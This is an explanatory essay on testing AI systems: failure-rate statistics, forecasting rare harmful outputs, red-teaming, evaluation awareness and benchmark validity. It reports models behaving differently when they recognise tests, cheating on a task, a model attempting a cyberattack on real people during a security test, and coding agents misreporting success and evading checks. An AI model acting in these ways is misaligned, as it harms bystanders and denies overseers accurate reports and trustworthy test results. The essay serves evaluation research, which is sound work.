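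*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found similar stability in a different kind of choice. In one case, rain is falling on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, and the model has to decide which to move under cover first. Across 262 reworded cases, none of the four models tested reliably changed how often it put the living creature first. Two judges had to approve every rewording, so the result covers careful paraphrases, not every way a user might ask the question.

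Political questionnaires have given less stable results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Political Compass, which places people on an economic scale and a social one, each running from −10 to 10. Rewording the English questionnaire moved four models by between 0.9 and 2.5 points on the economic scale. Changing the questionnaire's language shifted GPT-3.5 by 2.1 points with the official wording, but this shift disappeared with the reworded version. A tester who had used only the official wording might have reported the shift as a fact about the model.

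The setting in which a model is deployed may be a bigger problem than wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested 90 combinations of country and trait, and found that changing the setting significantly altered the model's preferences in 76% of them, against 34% for rewording. The paper describes the effect of rewording as incidental noise, which understates a change that affected a third of the combinations. But the effect of setting matters more when attributing a preference to a model, because the model may have that preference only in a particular job.

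A choice that stays the same however the question is worded can still have more than one explanation. A model that always recommends the treatment the patient prefers may give weight to patients' wishes, or it may favour any preference the text mentions. Paraphrases cannot distinguish these explanations, because every version mentions what the patient wants. A tester could instead add an irrelevant preference, such as that of the hospital's receptionist, and check whether the recommendation changes.

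## From tested cases to untested ones

A tester who has run the rota system on 200 invented wards wants to know what it will do on real ones next year. How well the results predict this depends on the number of test cases and how the tester chose them. With some AI systems, it also depends on whether the system behaves the same way outside a test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot n requests, drawn at random from those that users send, and finds no dangerous answer. By the same reasoning as for Angluin's random tests, a chatbot with a true failure rate of p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

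(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all n tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but passing every test does not show that.

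Even a low limit on the failure rate can allow many failures if the system is used heavily. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the chatbot could still fail once in 1,000 uses. At ten million uses a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
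| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The calculation applies to one planned test of one system. If a company tests 100 versions that each fail once in 1,000 uses, about five will get through 3,000 trials without a failure. It would be a mistake to release one of those five because of its clean record, or to drop a failure from the record. One failure in n trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a tester who repairs the fault needs a new set of trials to claim 3/n again.

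The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 requests are really 300 different requests, each in ten wordings. If rewording never changes whether the chatbot fails, the tester has learned only what 300 trials could show, and the limit is 1 in 100. For cases in between, survey statisticians divide the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5 and the 3,000 trials are worth about 545. The limit is then roughly 1 in 180, or 55,000 failures a day.

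The tester cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because every trial had the same result, and has to take a value from similar tests that did produce failures. High values are plausible for language models, since repeated runs of one system on the same METR task usually all had the same outcome.

### The mix of cases

Even many independent trials can give the wrong rate if the mix of cases tested differs from the mix in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures its accuracy as 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the program would be right 90.7% of the time on randomly chosen cats and dogs there.

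Either tester could have reached that figure by calculating the accuracy for each animal separately and weighting the two results by the real proportions. Wiesbrock wants testers of driverless trains to do something similar on a much larger scale. They would build a model of the conditions a train can meet, such as weather, signals and people near the track, including how likely each condition is and how the conditions are connected, then draw test cases from it. The results could be no more reliable than the probabilities, which may be little more than guesses for rare conditions.

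Weighting also cannot make up for too few trials in a rare category. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users ask about overdoses, and the tester has tried 30 such requests without a failure. The upper limit on the failure rate for that category is 1 in 10. Overdose questions could therefore lead to failures in up to 1 in 1,000 of all uses, however many other requests the tester has tried.

### Very high reliability

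Engineers may require an aircraft's flight-control computer to fail less than once per billion hours on average. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether testing could show this. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 342 years.

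Butler and Finelli considered two ways round the problem. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls as they find and repair faults, and extend the trend, but this also requires too much testing. Or they can have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. However, in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing by experiment that two versions are independent enough would take as long as testing the whole system.

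Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how far a clean record supports a forecast. If a tester starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and the system then runs for a time t without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time s without failing is

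t / (t + s)

After one clean year, the chance of a second is only 50%. For a 99% chance that the next ten years will be clean, the tester would need to have already seen 990 clean years.

A tester with good reason to expect a low failure rate, such as a simple design or a careful development process, can claim more than this formula allows, but has to justify that reason separately. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such evidence with test results would help, but not enough to establish rates as low as one in a billion for complex software. Their conclusion, like Butler and Finelli's, was about what anyone could demonstrate, and an aircraft computer may well be that reliable even if nobody can show it by testing.

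A company can run a chatbot on millions of test requests in a day, so time is less of an obstacle than it is with aircraft. But it still needs millions of requests that differ in ways that matter, and a reliable way to check the answers.

### How many miles a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars are a useful case, because people have both calculated how much testing they need and then let them drive that far. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as that, a company would need

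3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take around 8.8 billion miles, because the cars would have to be in nearly 100 fatal accidents first.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now covered almost exactly the shorter distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo's analysis of 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. With that many crashes, chance has little effect on the result. If the estimate for human drivers is right, random variation would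 put the reduction between about 79% and 85%.

The human figure is harder to check because it is an estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same streets, and people do not report every minor crash. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, cautions that the result depends on the method. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports independent work in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% and 82% figures do not necessarily conflict, since the studies cover different distances and may not have counted the same kinds of crash.

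The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes where they operate is therefore strong. But it doesn't show that Waymo has passed Kalra and Paddock's test, which concerns deaths. At the human rate, 271 million miles would lead to about three deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only one fatal accident, that would be weak evidence that they are safer, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one or none about one time in five. A single death would also raise the distance required by the test to about 435 million miles.

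Waymo has reported a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). That makes a lower death rate likely if whatever prevents serious crashes also prevents fatal ones. This assumption is reasonable, but the mileage does not establish it. The record is also an average over 271 million miles driven by past versions of the software in particular places, so it does not apply directly to snowy mountain roads or to next year's software.

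### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Injury crashes can help predict fatal ones because they are a milder form of the same kind of event. With language models, testers can apply this idea more precisely. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the chance that it would have answered may have been zero or one in 500. A tester cannot tell which from a single reply, but can send the same request thousands of times or, with access to the model's probabilities, calculate the chance of a particular answer directly.

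Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests usually rises in a regular way as the set grows. If Q(n) is the level that only one request in n exceeds, then for large n, approximately,

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the tester fits to the results. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest floods and the longest droughts. The researchers converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line at the high end. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it.

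Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If Q is this chance, −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. The forecast multiplies −ln Q by 0.75 again for every further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| Number of requests | −ln Q | Highest elicitation probability |
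|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 1 in 49 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures. But the forecast is that a set of 100,000 requests would contain one that produces a failure about once in every 49 attempts.

Many small probabilities can also add up to a large total risk, even if no single request is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk and found that it could be high even when no single request carried a high risk.

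Their main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each, tested between 100 and 1,000 of them, and used the results to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

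Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

To limit computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence for each substance, although a model could express the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers and checked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid a shutdown, asked with 100,000 sets of background instructions. However, a model's choice between two options may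 differ from what it would do with a real task.

The method assumes that the requests in use come from the same source as the requests in the test. This is doubtful for people who want harmful information, because they will try new approaches when old ones fail. The method also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the highest scores in the test, and with only ten scores, one unusual request can tilt it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over increases of up to about a thousandfold. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but nobody can check that by testing in advance, which is why people want a forecast.

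### Searching for failures on purpose

This kind of forecast would not reveal a combination lock, because every wrong code gives the same result. The line can only rise towards a failure if some tested requests come closer to it than others. Suppose a model misbehaves only after one particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10^20 such sequences, so a billion random ones would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of including it. All the other sequences might have an elicitation probability of zero.

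A failure triggered by those five words hardly affects the failure rate, because almost nobody will type them by accident. It matters a great deal, though, if somebody knows the words or if the phrase appears in a certain kind of document. The requests people make are then nothing like a random draw, and the rule of three applied to random words gives a correct limit on a rate of no practical interest.

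Testers therefore also search for failures deliberately, a practice AI companies call red-teaming. A person or a program tries a request, looks at how close the model came to failing, and changes the request to bring the model closer to failure, much as Balogh and Jelasity's program did to force illegal chess moves. With a chatbot, they can build on changes that make its refusals less firm.

A directed search can find within an hour a failure that random sampling would take more than a century to find. That failure disproves any claim that the system never fails and gives the developers an example to study, but it doesn't show how often the system fails. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can also miss common ones because it changed the wrong part of the input or kept pursuing a poor approach. A report that a search found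 nothing means little unless it also includes who searched, for how long and with what access to the system.

Forecasts can help testers decide where to search. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who can use an expensive model to write attack requests or a cheaper one to write many more. Forecasts made by the same method from small trials of each model identified the better choice 63% of the time. This was only slightly better than always picking the option that was usually better, which was right 54% of the time. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

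Testers can estimate a failure rate from a deliberately skewed sample if they know how they skewed it. Suppose heavy rain falls on 2% of a taxi's trips, and the tester makes half of the test trips rainy because failures seem more likely in rain. Each failure in the rain then counts as 1/25 of a failure, since rain was 25 times as common in the test as in use. This technique, called importance sampling, estimates the rate more precisely with the same number of trials if the tester has guessed correctly where the failures are.

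### When the system recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a system would respond to an input in use as it did in a test. People often behave differently when they are observed, which psychologists call reactivity. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring using an electronic monitoring system* (2014), Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used electronic counters on soap and gel dispensers in a Canadian hospital. They found that staff used dispensers within sight of an inspector about three times as often as those out of sight. More inspections of the same kind would have made the measured rate more precise, but it would still have been the rate under observation.

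The same problem arises with an AI system. Let p(test) be its failure rate in tests and p(use) its failure rate in use. The rule of three limits only p(test). Going from 3,000 trials without a failure to three million lowers that limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, but leaves the difference between p(test) and p(use) as uncertain as before.

Evaluation awareness is AI researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that recognises a test might look less capable than it is, or safer. It might also misjudge what the test is for and behave worse than it would in ordinary use.

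Models now commonly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without acting on it, so Anthropic's own figure is closer to what a tester needs. Its researchers used internal evidence to look for cases where treating the situation as a test had affected the model's choices. They found such cases in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%.

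In the worst case, where a model never fails when it recognises a test and recognises 96% of them, only 4% of the trials would be informative. The 3,000 clean trials would then count as 120, and the limit on the failure rate in use would be 1 in 40. If the model recognised 43% of the tests instead, they would count as 1,710 and the limit would be about 1 in 570. Nobody has shown that either assumption holds for Mythos 5.2. As cheema complains, Anthropic published hardly any estimate of the size or even the direction of recognition's effect on the model's behaviour. Without one, readers cannot tell whether to adjust the test results.

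### Does recognition change behaviour?

Researchers can test this like any other rival explanation, by changing what the model is told while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

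*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, for example when an agent meets a warning or a restriction partway through a long task. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose changed the success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions.

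The two results may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned both the test and the fact that the benchmark measured behaviour. A model told only that it is in a test might act as if the tester wants the task finished by any means. To separate the explanations, someone could rerun the cheating task with a line that mentions a benchmark but gives no purpose, and again with a line that gives a false purpose.

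All six of OpenAI's models did worse in the safety tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Other experiments have found the opposite effect. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. A tester therefore cannot assume that a score is too flattering, or correct all scores by the same amount. Finding the direction of the error requires an experiment on the particular model and test.

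Bad behaviour in a test remains evidence even if the model described the situation as unreal. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A belief that its targets were simulated, if it had one, therefore cannot explain all of its attacks. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

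The absence of remarks about being tested is weaker evidence than their presence. The forum review *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which a model behaved as if it had recognised a test but showed no sign of this in its written reasoning. Counts of how often models recognise tests are therefore likely to be too low if they are based on what models write.

### Bringing the test closer to use

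A system's state and inputs determine the probabilities of its outputs, so those probabilities can differ between a test and real use only if the state or inputs differ. If testers can remove those differences, they do not need to know what the model can recognise.

AISI has built a tool for this purpose that simulates realistic conditions of use, such as a coding assistant's working environment. Testers can check its realism by mixing records of tests with records of real use and asking people or other models to sort them. If the sorters do no better than chance, that is some evidence of realism, though a model under test may detect differences they missed. Longer tasks take more effort to simulate, because they may require a convincing company, with years of files and colleagues who answer email, rather than a single message.

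Testers can avoid inventing most of the input by replaying real conversations. A company takes a past conversation with a user, with permission and with personal details removed, and has the new model write the next reply. The input is real up to that point, but the user was responding to an older model and might have written something else to the new one. If the new model is an agent and takes a different action from the old one, there is no record of what would have happened next, so the tester has to simulate the rest. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will only start making once a more capable model exists.

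After a system is released, observers can measure its behaviour in use directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public collection and from Transluce, the researchers' own organisation. In about 2% of sessions, an agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted a test it could not convert. Severe cases of agents evading checks on their work also appeared in about 2% of sessions. These rates need no correction for an artificial setting, but they depend on whose sessions were collected, and people who share their coding sessions may not be typical.

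Observing a system in use can't prevent the first failures, but companies can limit the damage by releasing it in stages. If a chatbot with ten million expected uses a day first goes to 1% of its users, it will have three million uses in 30 days. If none of them leads to a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in a million for users like those. This assumes that every failure is noticed. If users and reviewers would catch only one failure in ten, a month without a report is equivalent to 300,000 trials without a failure. The limit is then 1 in 100,000, or up to 100 failures a day after full release.

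Observers can also look for signs of failure before one occurs. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among the requests users send. If it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 over a few weeks, the company has a warning even though every reply so far has been harmless. The company can also repeat the forecast with the latest requests, which makes it less dependent on users asking the same things they asked before the release.

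## Checking that a test measures what it claims to measure

Suppose a chatbot solves 940 of 1,000 school mathematics problems drawn at random from a much larger collection. The tester can be confident that it would solve about 94% of the whole collection. This does not establish that the chatbot is good at mathematical reasoning, because it may have seen many of the problems in training, or the collection may contain only problems with convenient numbers. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that changing only the names in arithmetic problems can shift a model's score drastically, which would be surprising if the score reflected reasoning alone.

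Reasoning ability is a construct, an attribute that testers can't observe directly and have to infer from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the intended construct. Psychologists have worked on construct validity since the 1950s and still disagree about what makes a test valid.

### Three accounts of validity

An experimenter needs an idea of hunger that goes beyond the time since the last meal to say that Tolman's measure fails for a sick rat. In 1955 the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct such as hunger gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations, which they called a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. A hungry rat should eat more and work harder for food, and it should do less of both after a meal. Hunger is whatever has these relations, and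 a measure of hunger gains support when the predictions hold for it.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, shows what such a network might look like for reasoning, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory's lowest level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number series, judging a syllogism or planning several steps ahead. Broad abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed, are weighted combinations of these tasks. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, which the theory explains by a general factor called g. So if a set of number series measures reasoning, high scorers should also do well on syllogisms and planning problems, and their scores should correlate less strongly with scores on speed tests.

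Cronbach and Meehl give three possible reasons for a failed prediction. The test may not measure the construct, the theoretical network behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the prediction poorly.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane asked whether the evidence justifies what people conclude from a test score and how they use it. Suppose a hospital wants to let its rota system settle nurses' complaints unsupervised because the system scored 90% on a reasoning test. On this inferential account, the hospital needs evidence for every step between the score and the decision: that the marking was correct, that the system would do as well on other questions of the same kind, that such questions predict sensible handling of complaints, and that the likely mistakes would be tolerable. The hospital would need much less evidence if it used the score only to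 choose which of two systems to try first.

The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom has defended a realist account since 2004. On his view, a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer measures temperature because temperature is real and a rise in it makes mercury expand. To show that a test measures reasoning ability in language models, a tester would have to show that models have this ability, that some have more of it than others, and that these differences cause the differences in scores. Correlations with other reasoning tests would not be enough, since a vocabulary test might correlate with them too.

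Freiesleben argues that the network account suits language models best. Borsboom's condition is hard to meet because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. The inferential account avoids this difficulty, but it does little to clarify what "reasoning" means and mixes measurement with the ethics of using the scores.

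Borsboom has objected that networks rarely give a psychological term a single meaning. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are sparse because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas a language model can take any number. This answers only part of the objection. If a network contains only correlations, swapping the names "reasoning" and "knowledge" throughout would not change any prediction, just as relabelling a machine's states does not change its behaviour. Only the content of the questions determines which name belongs where in the network, and someone has to read the questions to judge that.

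### Traits and methods

Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. Two questionnaires, for example, may agree because some people tick "yes" to almost everything. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised the multitrait-multimethod check to tell these two causes apart. The tester measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compares the correlations between the scores. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.

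Suppose a tester gives 100 language models four tests. Two are meant to measure reasoning and two are meant to measure factual knowledge. Each pair has one multiple-choice test and one written test marked by people. The correlations below are invented.

| Pair of tests | What the pair shares | Invented table A | Invented table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (choice) and reasoning (written) | Trait | 0.70 | 0.25 |
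| Knowledge (choice) and knowledge (written) | Trait | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning (choice) and knowledge (choice) | Method | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning (written) and knowledge (written) | Method | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning (choice) and knowledge (written) | Neither | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning (written) and knowledge (choice) | Neither | 0.30 | 0.25 |

For convergent validity, Campbell and Fiske wanted tests of the same trait to correlate substantially even when their methods differ. For discriminant validity, they wanted these correlations to be higher than those between tests of different traits, including tests that share a method. With three or more traits, the pattern of correlations among the traits should also be similar whichever method the tester uses.

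The tests in table A pass, but in table B the two reasoning tests correlate only weakly, while the multiple-choice tests of reasoning and knowledge correlate at 0.80. Those multiple-choice tests seem mainly to measure skill at multiple-choice questions, perhaps the ability to eliminate implausible options. A tester who had compared only two multiple-choice tests of reasoning would probably have found a high correlation and taken it as evidence that both measure reasoning.

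The check depends on the methods differing in a way that matters, as with converging operations. Four-option and five-option multiple-choice questions are nearly the same method, so agreement between them would show very little.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how the makers of language-model benchmarks connect their scores to what they claim to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From those, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

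The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the stored one.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
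| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a benchmark of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks because the data was easy to get | 39.3% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

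Nearly half of the definitions were of concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness, so the figure for definitions is less reassuring than it looks. Only about a third of the benchmarks came with a comparison to a similar benchmark, so most had no equivalent of even the first row of Campbell and Fiske's table.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out companies' private tests. There is little newer evidence, and it is no better. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. The group verified one, judged three flawed and could not get enough information about the other four.

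Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. They say benchmark makers should define the construct precisely and, if it has several parts, measure each part separately. Makers should also remove the influence of other skills. If a reasoning question requires knowledge of geography, they can test the geography separately to avoid counting ignorance as bad reasoning. If the benchmark requires answers in a strict format, they can let a model try again after a formatting error.

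The tasks should also represent the full range the claim covers. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that scores on these questions would not predict performance with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Test makers who reuse old questions should explain what they changed and compare results on the old and new versions.

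### Separating ability from size

Language models present a difficulty that Campbell and Fiske did not face, because a model with more weights, trained on more text, tends to do better at nearly everything. When the models compared differ greatly in size, all the tests may therefore correlate highly, and tests of reasoning may correlate as strongly with tests of knowledge as with each other. A psychologist might interpret this as a general ability like g, when the models may simply differ in size.

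A tester who knows the models' sizes can estimate how far the scores would still correlate among models of equal size. If r(RK) is the correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores, and r(RS) and r(KS) are their correlations with size, this partial correlation is

(r(RK) − r(RS) · r(KS)) / √((1 − r(RS)²)(1 − r(KS)²))

Suppose both sets of scores correlate with size at 0.9. If they correlate with each other at 0.81, their partial correlation controlling for size is zero, and size accounts for the whole correlation between them. If they correlate with each other at 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, so something besides size also contributes.

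But a larger model may score higher because it is more able, so removing the effect of size altogether would go too far. Kearns, who also helped review the 445 benchmarks, argues that existing statistical methods handle this badly. Social scientists have used latent factor models, in which a few hidden abilities and some measurement error produce all the scores. These models ignore size, so the main ability they find largely reflects size. Computer scientists have used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation. This method treats errors in the scores as ability, and its main component also tracks size.

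Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In a simplified form with one ability, it is

ability = a + b · log(size) + u

score = c + d · ability + e

where a, b, c and d are constants fitted to the data. The term u is the amount by which a model is more or less able than its size would suggest. The term e is error in a particular benchmark, such as a wrong answer in the marking key. Size affects the score only by way of ability.

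Kearns fitted the competing models to results from a public leaderboard of language models. The structured model did better than latent factor models on measures of fit that penalise needless complexity, and the dominant factor that had acted as a proxy for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method did.

The better predictions are the stronger evidence, because a statistical model can fit old data well by matching its quirks. But the tests all came from one collection, BIG-Bench Hard, so the abilities might still partly reflect a shared testing method. The approach also requires knowing the size of each AI model, which the leading AI companies usually keep secret.

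### Where these researchers disagree

Kearns suggests that many flawed benchmarks of mathematical reasoning can together give a good estimate, by the law of large numbers. That works if the flaws are independent, but the review of 445 benchmarks gives reasons to doubt this: 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and most relied on exact matching. By the survey statisticians' formula for related trials, 50 benchmarks whose errors had a pairwise correlation of just 0.2 would be worth fewer than five independent ones, and adding more of the same kind would hardly help.

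Freiesleben would start with a theory of how abilities relate and then write tests, while Kearns extracts abilities from existing tests. Freiesleben starts with a theory of human abilities partly because people will interpret the word "reasoning", applied to a model, as they do when they talk about each other. Kearns's results give a reason not to carry over the whole theory, since models differ enormously in size and human populations have no equivalent difference. Freiesleben accepts that the right theory for language models may differ from the human one. The safest use of the human theory is therefore to draw predictions from it and test them on models, without assuming they will hold.

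Freiesleben's network is also somewhat at odds with the advice to measure only the construct. The human theory predicts that good reasoners tend to have good memories. If a tester adjusts the reasoning scores until they no longer correlate with memory, the test may no longer measure what people mean by reasoning. A tester should remove the effect of memory on individual questions, for example by supplying the necessary facts, and leave any remaining correlation alone.

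### Two models with the same score

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched that score. Someone who takes the index as a measure of general ability would expect the two models to do about equally well at office work.

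Epoch checked this on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People marked each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the full standard on any task. Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Fable 5.2.

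The same prediction had held a few weeks earlier for the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. They scored 166 and 164 on the index, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and both averaged 65% in Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*. The index is therefore somewhat related to this kind of work, but evidently not closely enough for a buyer to rely on it when choosing between two models.

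The work scores can also be misread. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it met may be the easier ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models.

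There are at least five possible explanations for the 17-point gap.

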